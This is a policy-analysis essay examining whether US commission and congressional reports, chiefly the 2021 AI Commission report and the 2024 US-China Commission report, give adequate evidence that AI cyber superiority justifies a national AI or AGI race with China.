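# AI cyber superiority as an argument for a national AI race in US commission and congressional reports

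## The bodies, the claim and a yardstick for evidence

Since 2021, several official bodies in Washington have urged the United States to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before China does. Their argument is a race rationale, a reason to build faster because a rival might get there first. The reasons they give range from economic growth to military power, and include cyber conflict, which means attacking and defending computer networks.

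The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the AI Commission) published its final report in March 2021 and presented it as "a strategy for winning the AI era". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, or the US-China Commission) went further in November 2024. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that match or exceed human capabilities across all cognitive domains. Whether cyber power justifies a program on that scale depends on what such bodies claim about it and what evidence they offer. It also helps to know who is making each claim, since news stories often report a commission's findings alongside a witness's opinions.

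### Commissions, committees and studies

A statutory commission is a panel that Congress sets up by law to study a problem and report back. US law does not define the broader term "congressional commission", but *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, defines it as an independent body that Congress establishes for a limited time in an advisory or commemorative role. Under this definition, the body also reports to Congress, and legislators choose at least some of its members. Congress has created more than 170 of these commissions since 1989. Most members are subject experts, current or former officials, or private citizens.

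The US-China Commission fits this pattern except that Congress gave it no end date. The law calls for a report each year, beginning in 2002. The Speaker and the minority leader of the House and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate each pick three of its 12 members for two-year terms, according to the USCC's *Fact Sheet*, so each party fills half the seats. Under the charter on the USCC website, appointees must have expertise in national security and US-China relations, and all of them hold security clearances. They can take testimony under oath and request information from the Defense Department and the CIA. Congress also requires every annual report to discuss eleven topics, which include China's cyber capabilities and operations but do not name artificial intelligence.

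According to the transmittal letter in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commission held six public hearings with 59 witnesses and received classified briefings for the report, and all 12 members voted to approve it. The report makes 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners marked as the most important. The 2026 edition makes 30, also with ten marked as the most important, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). A unanimous vote is good evidence of agreement across party lines, but much weaker evidence that any particular claim is correct. A single vote on a whole report also doesn't show how strongly each commissioner supported each recommendation.

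The AI Commission was a temporary body with a narrower subject. Congress established it as an independent commission within the executive branch in section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members, and Inside Defense reported that the law let the Pentagon select two. According to the preface of the NSCAI's *Final Report*, its task was to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defense. Its members therefore started from the premise that the country needed more AI, although Congress also told them to examine ethical concerns and the risks of military use. They did much of their work in public, deliberating in open session for about 15 hours and posting more than 700 pages of draft material for comment.

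Committees are different because their members are sitting legislators, whom the House and Senate assign largely on the advice of the parties. At a hearing, these members question witnesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) distinguishes legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation hearings, which all have the formal purpose of gathering information. The chair has wide latitude in organizing a hearing. The committee does not have to agree with what it hears or draft a bill from it. If a witness testifies that AI will give China an edge in cyber attack, that statement enters the public record as the witness's view, and it becomes the committee's view only if the committee adopts it.

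A congressional committee can adopt the claim in a report. The U.S. Senate describes its committees as bodies that gather and evaluate information and recommend courses of action to the full chamber, and a report is one way to do this. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), produced with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), is a recent example. It covers the spread of Chinese AI models in American companies and contains five findings, a set of recommendations, a public annex on the Chinese developer Zhipu and the cyber branch of China's military, and a classified annex. The two chairmen released the report and supplied its foreword. With any such document, it helps to check whether the whole membership endorsed it or mainly the majority. Party leaders or a committee chair can also assemble a task force of legislators to study one subject, usually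 for a year or two, and task forces publish similar reports.

Finally, a commission or committee can pay outsiders to do research. The US-China Commission publishes this research alongside reports by its own staff, according to the website for its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). A commissioned study may be the most careful of all these documents, since its authors often have months to spend on one question. But its findings are only the authors' own until the commissioners adopt them in a report they vote on.

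Policy commissions lack the power to carry out their recommendations, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and so do witnesses, contractors and task forces. A committee can send a bill to its chamber, but a new national program would still need both chambers to pass a law and provide the money. Commissions can still influence Congress, which adopted a number of the AI Commission's proposals in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, before the commission's final report came out. Critics complain that decision-makers mostly ignore commissions, while defenders value their expertise and the publicity they bring to a subject.

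### Three strengths of claim

People who warn Congress about AI and cyber conflict can be making different claims. The weakest, the cyber threat claim, is that AI makes attacks on the United States more frequent or more damaging. Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to search hospital software for flaws, and its break-ins rise from two a month to ten. The claim would be true no matter which country had the best AI, and the obvious remedy would be better hospital security.

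The cyber advantage claim adds a comparison between states, in which the one with better AI gains an edge in cyber attack, defense or both. If American systems found a flaw in a widely used operating system a month before Chinese systems did, US agencies could repair their own machines and exploit the flaw on other people's. The edge would last only that month. Keeping such an edge could be worth a lot of money, but both countries would still have working networks.

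According to the cyber dominance claim, a large AI lead would let one state defeat or disable a rival's networks or forces by cyber means. For example, the leading state could shut down its opponent's air defenses and command links in the first hour of a war and keep them down. If this is possible, coming second looks intolerable, which is why arguments for a race rely so heavily on the claim.

Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. A thousand documented cases of AI-assisted theft would establish the threat claim but provide almost no evidence about whether one country can disarm another through its networks. Readers can easily miss the shift between these claims in a short report, where a paragraph about recent intrusions can come just before a sentence about strategic superiority.

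### From AI progress to a national program

Even the dominance claim, if true, is not yet a case for a government program. Anyone who wants to argue from AI progress to a national race on cyber grounds has to accept five propositions:

1. Progress in AI greatly raises cyber capability.
2. The country in the lead gains from this before its rivals can defend themselves or catch up.
3. The gain is decisive, in the sense that it settles who would win a conflict or who can coerce whom.
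4. The rival is pursuing the same capability.
5. A government program secures the lead better than the alternatives do.

Each part of the claim needs different evidence. Tests and real incidents can show how much AI adds to an attacker's skill. They are less useful for judging timing, which depends on how fast defenders repair flaws and how soon rivals copy or steal a leading model. If the follower is only months behind, the leader may gain no lasting benefit from moving first. Whether an advantage would be decisive is a military question, because a country with backup communications, isolated networks and nuclear weapons may be able to absorb a great deal of damage and still fight.

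The remaining two propositions have little to do with cyber technology. Determining whether China is racing toward the same goal requires evidence about Chinese plans and budgets. Defending a government program requires comparing it with alternatives, such as leaving development to private companies, restricting chip exports, spending the money on network defense, or seeking an agreement with China. No demonstration of an AI system's hacking skill can settle that comparison.

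A small calculation shows how the chain behaves. Suppose each proposition is 80% likely, given that the ones before it are true. The probability that all five hold is then the product:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A reader who finds every step quite plausible should still think the whole argument has only about a one-in-three chance of being right. The 80% figures are made up to show the argument's structure. Each step would have to be about 87% likely for the whole argument to have an even chance of being right.

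Advocates of a program have two fair replies. The first is that the probabilities are conditional, so they can be higher than they look at first. Someone already convinced that AI brings a decisive cyber advantage should find it more likely that China wants it too, and anyone who overlooks this will multiply numbers that are too small. The second is that a one-in-three chance that a rival could switch off the country's defenses would justify a lot of spending. A program might also rest on economic or scientific grounds that don't depend on this chain of claims. But advocates who argue from high stakes also have to count the program's costs and dangers, including the chance that it spurs the rival to go faster.

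### Intelligence Community Directive 203

Intelligence agencies work daily from incomplete evidence to judge what a foreign power can do and what it intends. Congress ordered in 2004 that somebody hold their analysis to proper standards. The rules are now in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. James Clapper, then the director, signed the directive in January 2015 to replace a version from 2007.

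The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources of intelligence. Analysis must also meet nine "tradecraft standards", or rules of method. Some, such as the one on charts and maps, matter little for judging a commission's report, but others are central. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, including possible bias and the age of the information. They must distinguish evidence from assumptions, state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it, and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. They must also assess plausible alternatives, especially when the subject is uncertain or when an unlikely event could have very large effects, and both conditions apply to arguments about AGI and cyber war.

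The rules on uncertainty require analysts to express likelihood in fixed terms with fixed ranges, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). "Likely" means 55–80%, and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence refers to the quality of the evidence behind a judgment, and analysts may not state it in the same sentence as a likelihood. If each of the five propositions is "likely" given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is between 5% and 33%, rising to between 33% and 77% if each is "very likely". An author who writes that AI "will" give the leader a decisive advantage hasn't said which range applies.

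For reading commission and committee documents, the directive boils down to a few questions:

- What are the sources, how good are they, and can a reader trace the main claims back to them?
- How likely do the authors think the outcome is, and how firm is the basis for that judgment?
- Which statements are evidence and which are assumptions, and what happens to the conclusion if a central assumption fails?
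- Which other explanations and outcomes did the authors consider?
- Does the conclusion follow from the evidence, including the evidence against it?

Advisory commissions do not have to meet these standards. The directive applies only to the intelligence community, and one of its core rules would make no sense for the US-China Commission. Intelligence analysts may not shape their findings to suit a policy, and their agencies do not make policy recommendations. The law requires the commission to make such recommendations, so it would be unfair to fault it for advocacy.

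The comparison is still fair where a commission makes factual claims and forecasts, because a claim about Chinese capabilities needs the same support whoever makes it. Legislators read such claims alongside intelligence assessments and may act on either. The US-China Commission is also well placed to meet the standard, because it has members with security clearances, a professional staff and a legal means of getting information from the agencies. Companies and universities use the rules too, and participants in the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) compared how they, intelligence agencies and allied governments put them into practice.

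The nine tradecraft standards work better as questions than as a scoring scheme. ODNI has a rating scale for scoring documents against them, but van Gelder (2019) questioned whether its scores are reliable or valid, and whether an overall score makes sense. An essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, objects that usefulness to decision-makers is listed only fifth among the standards, although analysis that arrives late or bears on no decision is useless. By that measure, a blunt recommendation with weak sourcing may serve Congress better than a careful paper that goes unfinished by its readers.

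Secrecy also limits the comparison. The US-China Commission submits a classified version of its report each year, and the 2026 House report has a classified annex, so a claim with no published support may rest on evidence the public cannot see. Outside readers can judge only whether the published evidence is enough to support the published conclusion.

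## The 2021 AI Commission report and its explicit cyber argument

In its 2021 report, the AI Commission linked AI, cyber conflict and competition with China, more than three years before the US-China Commission called for a national AGI program. The report includes notes for many of its claims, so readers can check the basis for the cyber argument.

The commissioners approved the final report at an online public meeting on March 1, 2021, and submitted it to Congress and the president that day. The vote was unanimous, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report is 756 pages long, as VentureBeat noted. Eight of its 16 chapters deal with defense and eight with the technology competition, and companion "blueprints" give agencies detailed steps. Cyber attack is one of five threats in the first chapter, so the cyber argument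 fills only a small part of the report.

### Members, methods and conflicts of interest

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice-chair. Four other members held senior jobs at large technology companies: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andrew Jassy at Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google Cloud. Steve Chien worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Gilman Louie had founded In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the intelligence agencies. The other seven members were Mignon Clyburn, Chris Darby, Kenneth Ford, José-Marie Griffiths, William Mark, Jason Matheny and Katharina McFarland.

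In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Yll Bajraktari described two years of meetings with hundreds of people from companies, universities, civil society and government, and "countless" briefings, some classified. He wrote that nearly all of these partners agreed that AI is enormously powerful, that the country urgently needs to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use. None of these points concerns cyber attack, so the agreement does not specifically support the cyber claims.

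Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* raised the question of whose values the report represented, given that Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had people on the 15-member panel. The companies stood to benefit because the commissioners wanted the government to use far more AI and to pay for a national research infrastructure that included cloud computing. Horvitz answered that the commission had involved civil society groups and academics, and that he had abstained from work on recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector. VentureBeat reported that he and Moore abstained on Chapters 2 and 11, which cover the foundations of military AI and the funding of AI research. It named no other abstainers, although Oracle and Amazon also sell cloud services. These ties are a good reason to scrutinize the case for spending, but they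 reveal little about whether the cyber claims are true. Commissioners from these companies also brought technical knowledge that a panel of former officials might have lacked.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued the commission to enforce its transparency obligations, and a judge ordered the commissioners to give notice of their meetings, open them to the public and make records available, according to Defense One. In NSCAI's *Preface* to the report, the commissioners described transparency as one of their two guiding principles. They said they had answered more than two dozen Freedom of Information Act requests and released over 2,500 pages of material, but did not mention the lawsuit. At least some of the openness that makes their work easy to check was therefore required by law.

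### The cyber claims

NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the online summary of Chapter 1, begins by conceding that adversaries don't need AI to carry out widespread cyber attacks or steal large amounts of data, and that AI was only starting to change such attacks. The table sorts the main statements relevant to cyber conflict from this summary, the executive summary, and the opening letter, Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*.

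| Statement | Where | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes cyber attacks faster, stealthier, more tailored and larger in scale | Chapter 1 | Threat |
| US adversaries have a clear path to much more effective attack and espionage campaigns | Chapter 1 | Threat |
| States, criminals and terrorists will conduct AI-powered cyber attacks | Letter | Threat |
| AI-enabled attacks so far are the tip of the iceberg | Executive summary | Threat |
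| People cannot keep up with AI-enabled cyber attacks without help from AI | Executive summary | Advantage |
| A machine that acts faster and more accurately than a person gives an edge in any field | Executive summary | Advantage, in general terms |
| Advances in AI confer significant first-mover advantages | Executive summary | Advantage, with no mention of cyber |

None of these statements amounts to the dominance claim. The closest is a warning that facing AI-capable adversaries without using AI is "an invitation to disaster", but this applies to a defender with no AI at all. A country with the second-best AI could still defend its networks at machine speed, so the warning is a strong argument for adopting AI but a weaker one for needing to lead in it.

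At the March 1 meeting, Work said AI tools "will be weapons of first resort, particularly between great powers", according to The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds*. He added that AI would accelerate cyber attacks and disinformation, and that the commissioners didn't believe there was any debate on the point. In their letter, he and Schmidt had been more careful, writing only that they "fear" such a future.

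NSCAI's January 2021 *Draft Final Report* explains that states and groups who want to challenge the United States without a direct military confrontation will use AI to amplify the tools they already have. "First resort" is thus a forecast of how early and how readily adversaries will turn to AI. It describes a threat, not a decisive weapon, and leaves open who would win.

### The evidence in the notes

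In the chapter's passage on cyber attacks, the commissioners wrote that malware in the AI era would be able to mutate into thousands of forms. They added that such polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its own code so that antivirus programs fail to recognize it, already made up more than 90% of malicious executable files. They took this figure from a 2018 report by Webroot, a security company. Programmers were writing polymorphic malware long before modern machine learning, so the figure shows that defenders already had a hard problem, but it doesn't show how much worse AI makes it.

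The commissioners cited three technical sources for the claim that AI tools could already find software flaws, conceal malware and attack selectively. The first was a 2019 review of machine learning in fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding a program malformed inputs until something breaks. The second was DeepExploit, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub that automates penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a system to find its weaknesses. The third was DeepLocker, a 2018 demonstration by IBM researchers of stealthy AI-powered malware. These sources are decent evidence that the techniques could work, but they don't show that any state had used them against a real target, or how they compared with a skilled human team.

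The forecast of a "clear path" to better attacks rests on the proceedings of a 2019 National Academies workshop, a survey article and two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These are reasonable sources for a forecast. The chapter's notes also mention real intrusions, including the data theft from the credit agency Equifax and the SolarWinds attack, which reached its victims through a software supplier. The commissioners used these cases to illustrate data theft and weak supply chains, and did not claim that the attackers used AI.

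The chapter does best on sourcing when judged by the questions drawn from Intelligence Community Directive 203, because a reader can trace most of its cyber claims to a named document. It does worse on uncertainty. The commissioners admitted that they didn't know which methods of attack would dominate, but otherwise wrote about what AI "will" do without giving probabilities or stating their confidence. Work's remark that there was no debate expressed even more certainty.

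Schmidt and Work were franker in their letter, conceding that much remained to be learned about the power and limits of AI. They quoted Henry Kissinger's observation that leaders have the most room to act when they know the least. This is a fair argument for moving early, but it would apply to any serious threat that experts don't yet understand, so it doesn't show how much to spend on this one.

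The largest gap in the argument is that the commissioners expected AI to improve both attack and defense but did not estimate which would gain more. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the country with better AI would be safer or would just face faster attacks with faster defenses. The classified briefings may have covered this, but the published chapter summary does not.

### What the commissioners asked for

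The commissioners' cyber argument leads most directly to their call for AI-enabled cyber defenses. They wanted national security agencies to equip their own networks with the sensors needed to train AI systems, and to test those systems at large scale under realistic conditions. The systems would share threat information at machine speed, spot unusual behavior and contain malware. The commissioners also wanted a Joint Cyber Planning and Operations Center, modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center, where several agencies would pool intelligence and coordinate their responses. They took the idea from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which had published a report on cyber policy a year earlier.

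The commissioners cautioned that AI "can't defend inherently vulnerable digital infrastructure". An old medical device with a flaw that nobody can repair stays vulnerable however good its monitoring software is. They therefore urged Congress to keep carrying out the Solarium recommendations as a foundation, which is a sensible remedy for a claimed threat.

The demand that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies be "AI-ready" by 2025 has a looser connection to cyber conflict. It covered shared digital infrastructure, a trained workforce, faster purchasing, and new ways of fighting. Cyber attacks were one reason for it, alongside disinformation, drone swarms and missiles. Rapid adoption also carried a cyber risk, because putting AI into every agency by 2025 would have given attackers many more AI systems to target. The commissioners recognized this risk and listed attacks on AI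 systems as a separate threat. They cited a survey in which only three of 28 organizations had the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and an estimate that less than 1% of AI research funding went to security. They proposed a national framework for assuring AI systems and dedicated "red teams" to attack them in tests.

The connection to the $40 billion is weaker still. That money was meant to expand federal AI research and open it to more people. Schmidt and Work called it "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the following years. Their executive summary asks Congress to double non-defense AI research funding every year until it reaches $32 billion in 2026. They wanted perhaps $35 billion more to revive chip manufacturing. For comparison, they cited the $10 billion that Congress and President Eisenhower committed to interstate highways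 in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 money.

The 2021 AI Commission report justified the research money mainly by the soaring cost of computing power and data, and by the worry that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the next breakthroughs. Chapter 1's claims about cyber attack, if accepted, are a good reason to fund better network defense, but the case for spending $40 billion also depends on the economic, scientific and military arguments in the rest of the report.

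### First-mover advantage, AGI and the moon race

Near the end of the executive summary, the commissioners included among the things "we know" that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". This is one of the most important premises in any argument for a race, but they gave no source for it in the summary and didn't say how long the advantage would last or whether it applied to cyber conflict.

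Schmidt and Work's own description of AI weakens the argument for being first. They called it "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", and the January draft said AI-enabled tools and mutating malware were already "in the hands of hackers". If attack tools spread that easily, being first with them brings only a short-lived edge. The two views are compatible if the first-mover advantage applies only to the most advanced systems, which the draft called prohibitively expensive for many, and not to older tools that anyone can download. But much of the cyber threat in the report comes from those older tools.

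The commissioners had stronger evidence that China was competing. The draft cites China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and describes China as already an AI peer in some areas. Schmidt told the March 1 meeting that the United States was ahead but that China was catching up. This is good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI generally, but much weaker evidence that it was pursuing a decisive cyber weapon.

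The commissioners were restrained about AGI. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* stated that AI systems to date had shown "narrow and deep competencies" that differed fundamentally from human abilities, and that even the best systems lacked common sense. It treated more general AI as one of several research frontiers, alongside areas such as human-machine teamwork and more efficient learning. It also warned that AI is hard to forecast, since few people five years earlier would have predicted programs that write almost like humans. The executive summary does not propose a program to acquire AGI.

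The commissioners wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". They described AI as a constellation of technologies rather than a single breakthrough. Progress in it depends on talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. Reaching the moon was one well-defined achievement, and everyone could see who did it first. In AI, a country could lead in chips but trail in putting the technology to use, and nobody could name the day it had won. So the commissioners recommended many separate measures, from immigration reform to a digital service academy, rather than the one big project a moon race would have called for.

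### Critics and supporters

Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) praises the report as the concrete, comprehensive plan the country needed to stay ahead, and argues that it should be the start of a wider technology strategy. The sharpest criticism comes in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, which compares the report to Cold War warnings of a weapons "gap", with China in the Soviet role. The commentary argues that the proposals would feed an arms race and draw money away from medicine and climate change. It urges members of Congress to ask whether AI will really be the deciding factor on future battlefields before they accept the proposals. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* also finds a "distinct Cold War character" in the commissioners' portrayal of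 AI as deciding future conflicts.

This objection points to a real weakness. The commissioners wrote that future warfare "will pit algorithm against algorithm", and a critic may fairly ask how they knew that algorithms would matter more than ships, missiles or geography. But The Nation's piece is about the battlefield and does not address the cyber claims. It also goes too far in predicting that top universities would become outposts of the Defense Department, since the January draft said that most AI progress should stay with universities and the private sector.

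The report partly answers the charge of starting an arms race. The commissioners proposed talks with rivals on how AI affects stability in a crisis. They also proposed a public commitment that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, which they hoped Russia and China would match. The draft warned that hurrying would be "counterproductive and dangerous" if it made Americans lose confidence in AI. Schmidt and Work dismissed the objection about cost without answering it, writing that this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy".

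Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said in a statement to VentureBeat and other outlets that the commissioners had acknowledged some of AI's dangers, but should have insisted that civil rights protections be in place before intelligence agencies and the military deployed it widely.

### How the cyber forecasts turned out

The forecast that states would conduct AI-powered cyber attacks has come true. In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical operations against about 30 targets, according to *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026). The commissioners deserve credit for the forecast, which proved better than their evidence for it. Their notes cited mutating malware and penetration-testing scripts, which were very different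 from these agents, though they had said that they didn't know which methods would prevail.

The evidence for the advantage claim is more mixed. In September 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them scale up their work and respond to attacks in real time, but warned that this might not last (CNAS 2025). The center's full report, *Tipping the Scales* (2025), adds that whether AI tools favor attack or defense "is not predetermined" and depends partly on choices about research and deployment. These findings fit the commissioners' view that defenders need AI, but suggest that the situation up to 2025 was less grim than the commissioners described.

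By the summer of 2026, expert opinion had become more pessimistic, at least about the short term. The National Academies, whose 2019 workshop the commissioners had relied on, published a new expert consultation, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). One of its co-authors told ASU News, in *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), that attackers have the advantage in the near term. Over a longer period, according to the consultation, AI may make defenses fundamentally stronger. The consultation also casts doubt on lasting first-mover advantages. According to its analysis, export controls and restricted access to advanced models should slow the spread of offensive capabilities, but are unlikely to hold for long while the technology diffuses so quickly.

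The commission's call for AI-enabled defenses is still good advice, partly because much of the work remained undone. In 2026, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, still urged organizations to deploy such defenses, ideally within months. The commissioners also forecast that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI and that US forces could lose their technical edge. These were two of their larger forecasts, and both had horizons of about a decade and are still open.

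### The commission's private successor

The commission's work continued at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private successor whose staff included Bajraktari and other veterans of the commission. Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues wrote in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (2024) that many on the team had been tracking AGI since their early days there. SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rated AI leadership between the US and China as "contested", with moderate confidence, stating its uncertainty more explicitly than the 2021 report did. It also suggested that AGI could arrive as soon as 2025–2027, citing an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

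By January 2025, SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* had called for several "moonshot" programs, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI for national security. The commissioners had not proposed this kind of program in 2021. The memorandum kept the contrast with the space race but drew a new conclusion from it, arguing that the country could afford more than one moonshot at once because AGI is not purely a matter of hardware.

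The memo's language is also much closer to the dominance claim. Under the heading "Dominate Offense & Defense", it calls for presidential options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems, and argues that the country organized too late for cyber warfare and should not repeat the mistake. It doesn't explain how an AGI lead would let the United States disable a rival's networks. Its list of threats that would call for such options includes autonomous cyber attack systems, and the only source it cites for that list is page 43 of the AI Commission's 2021 report.

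## The 2024 US-China Commission report and its printed evidence

The US-China Commission put a national AGI program at the top of the recommendations in its annual report, published on November 19, 2024, about two months before the SCSP memorandum. The supporting material is in Chapter 3, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries and has 626 endnotes. Readers can compare the recommendation with the printed evidence and see how much of that evidence concerns cyber conflict.

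All 12 commissioners approved the text, which is current as of October 11, 2024, according to the transmittal letter in the USCC summary volume. Only one of their six hearings, in February 2024, was about emerging technologies. The others dealt with consumer products, China's ability to keep US forces out of a regional war, the Middle East, economic strategy, and stockpiling for a conflict. The commissioners and their staff also consulted experts and open sources for Chapter 3.

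### The text of the recommendation

The commissioners asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. To do this, Congress would give the executive branch funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies and others, "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". It would also direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

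Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so a company that builds a data center for the government may lose its customer before it recovers the cost. Multiyear contracts reduce that risk. A DX rating is the highest priority in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before others. If the program and a hospital chain both ordered chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, Nvidia would have to fill the program's order first, even if the hospital chain had ordered months earlier. The rating provides no money and no right to seize anything, although MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, loosely described it as giving AI programs "top funding and resources".

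The commissioners named no budget, deadline or lead agency. They didn't say who would be allowed to use the finished system, or whether the government would merge competing laboratories, hire them as contractors or build its own. "Ecosystem" is a broad word that might cover chips, servers, cooling equipment and even the transformers that connect a data center to the grid.

The definition of AGI is also inconsistent. The commissioners wrote that people generally use the term for systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added in the same sentence that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that did everything, including writing software, about as well as an ordinary professional would meet the first standard but not the second.

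The difference is large for cyber conflict. Machines as good as ordinary hackers would help a country by giving it many more hackers, but it could partly achieve that by hiring. Machines better than the best hackers might find flaws that no human team could, and the cyber dominance claim depends on something like that. A program manager with only this definition would not know which to build.

Early quotations of the sentence, including MeriTalk's, have AGI "usurp" the sharpest human minds. The current text has "surpass", which makes better sense but does not resolve the contradiction.

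### An American lead

The commission described the United States and China as "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies overall, with the leader varying by field. In AI, it found that the United States was ahead in most of what an advanced system needs and that China was having "mixed success".

The US lead over China was clearest in chips. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated in August 2024 that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. American companies dominated chip design but relied almost entirely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, so the lead was partly Taiwan's. The commissioners judged that China was unlikely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips by itself, at least with current technology. They added that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing equipment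 that commercial uses do. A country with too few chips to serve hundreds of millions of chatbot users could therefore still have plenty for its military hackers.

The United States also led in total computing power. OpenAI, Google and Meta were building systems with tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, which most Chinese companies could not obtain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67% of the global cloud market, compared with roughly 8% for the three largest Chinese providers. But cloud services also weakened the US lead, because export controls restrict the shipment of a chip and not necessarily its use over the internet. A Reuters investigation found that Chinese state-linked entities had used controlled Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud and other providers.

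The evidence on AI models was weaker, consisting of informed opinions rather than measurements. More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the *New York Times* in February 2024 that Chinese companies trailed by at least a year in generative AI, which produces text, images and code. In April, Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, put the gap at two years or more. By June, some analysts thought that two Chinese models had matched GPT-4 on some measures. GPT-4 was by then 15 months old, so even this view is consistent with a lag of about a year. The commissioners acknowledged that comparing models is difficult.

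These findings make a national AGI program harder to justify, because private companies had built the American lead without one, with help from export controls. They don't refute the race rationale, since a country in the lead can still lose. But the commissioners needed to show that a national program would protect the lead better than the existing approach, and Chapter 3 doesn't compare the two. Another of the report's ten most important recommendations offered an alternative, which was to strengthen the office that enforces export controls and create a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technologies.

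The commissioners came closest to arguing for a government program when they discussed open models, which anyone can download and modify. They wrote that Chinese companies had made many of their early gains by building on American open models. At a July 2024 conference in Shanghai, a dozen technologists and researchers from Chinese companies said open-source technology was a key reason for their country's rapid progress. A secret national program might keep some American models out of Chinese companies' hands, but the commissioners did not make that argument. None of Chapter 3's recommendations deals with open models or renting chips through the cloud.

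Chapter 3 also has some evidence about how well governments run technology drives, all of it about China. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that most of China's "guidance funds", which mix state and private money, fell short of their goals because of bureaucracy, poor management and aversion to risk. State support worked much better in batteries. China spent at least $230.9 billion on electric vehicles and batteries between 2009 and 2023, and its leading producers held 77% of the world's battery production capacity in 2022. This success is weak evidence that a crash program would produce AGI, because batteries are a known product that gets cheaper with mass production, while nobody yet knew how to build AGI.

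### Military AI and the missing cyber argument

At the start of their AI section, the commissioners wrote that leadership in AI "has the potential to reshape the global balance of power", citing a December 2023 paper from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. This is a weak source for a claim on which so much else depends. MeriTalk's report went further, mentioning concerns about "the potential for AGI to tilt the global balance of power". In Chapter 3, the commissioners wrote this about AI and other emerging technologies, not AGI.

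The pages on Chinese military AI have four main subsections. The first covers surveillance. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, wants AI to process images and signals faster, which could help it find American forces in a war over Taiwan. The second covers AI that would help commanders plan and react in battle. The third covers autonomous weapons such as the Blowfish A2, an armed unmanned helicopter that reportedly uses AI to identify ships, vehicles and people.

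The last subsection covers influence operations. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that a group linked to the Chinese Communist Party had used AI-generated content in campaigns across 175 websites and 58 languages. The group spread a story that the US government had started the Maui wildfires on purpose, and it tried to discredit candidates in Taiwan's 2024 elections. These operations use computer networks to influence public opinion and don't involve breaking into systems.

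There is no subsection on offensive cyber operations, and cyber conflict comes up only in passing. The most relevant sentence is the first one on military AI, where the commissioners wrote that AI will support Chinese efforts to "exploit vulnerabilities in the technology systems the United States deploys on the battlefield". This could mean hacking, jamming a radio link or fooling a sensor, and they didn't say which they meant. Even if it means hacking, it is at most a cyber advantage claim.

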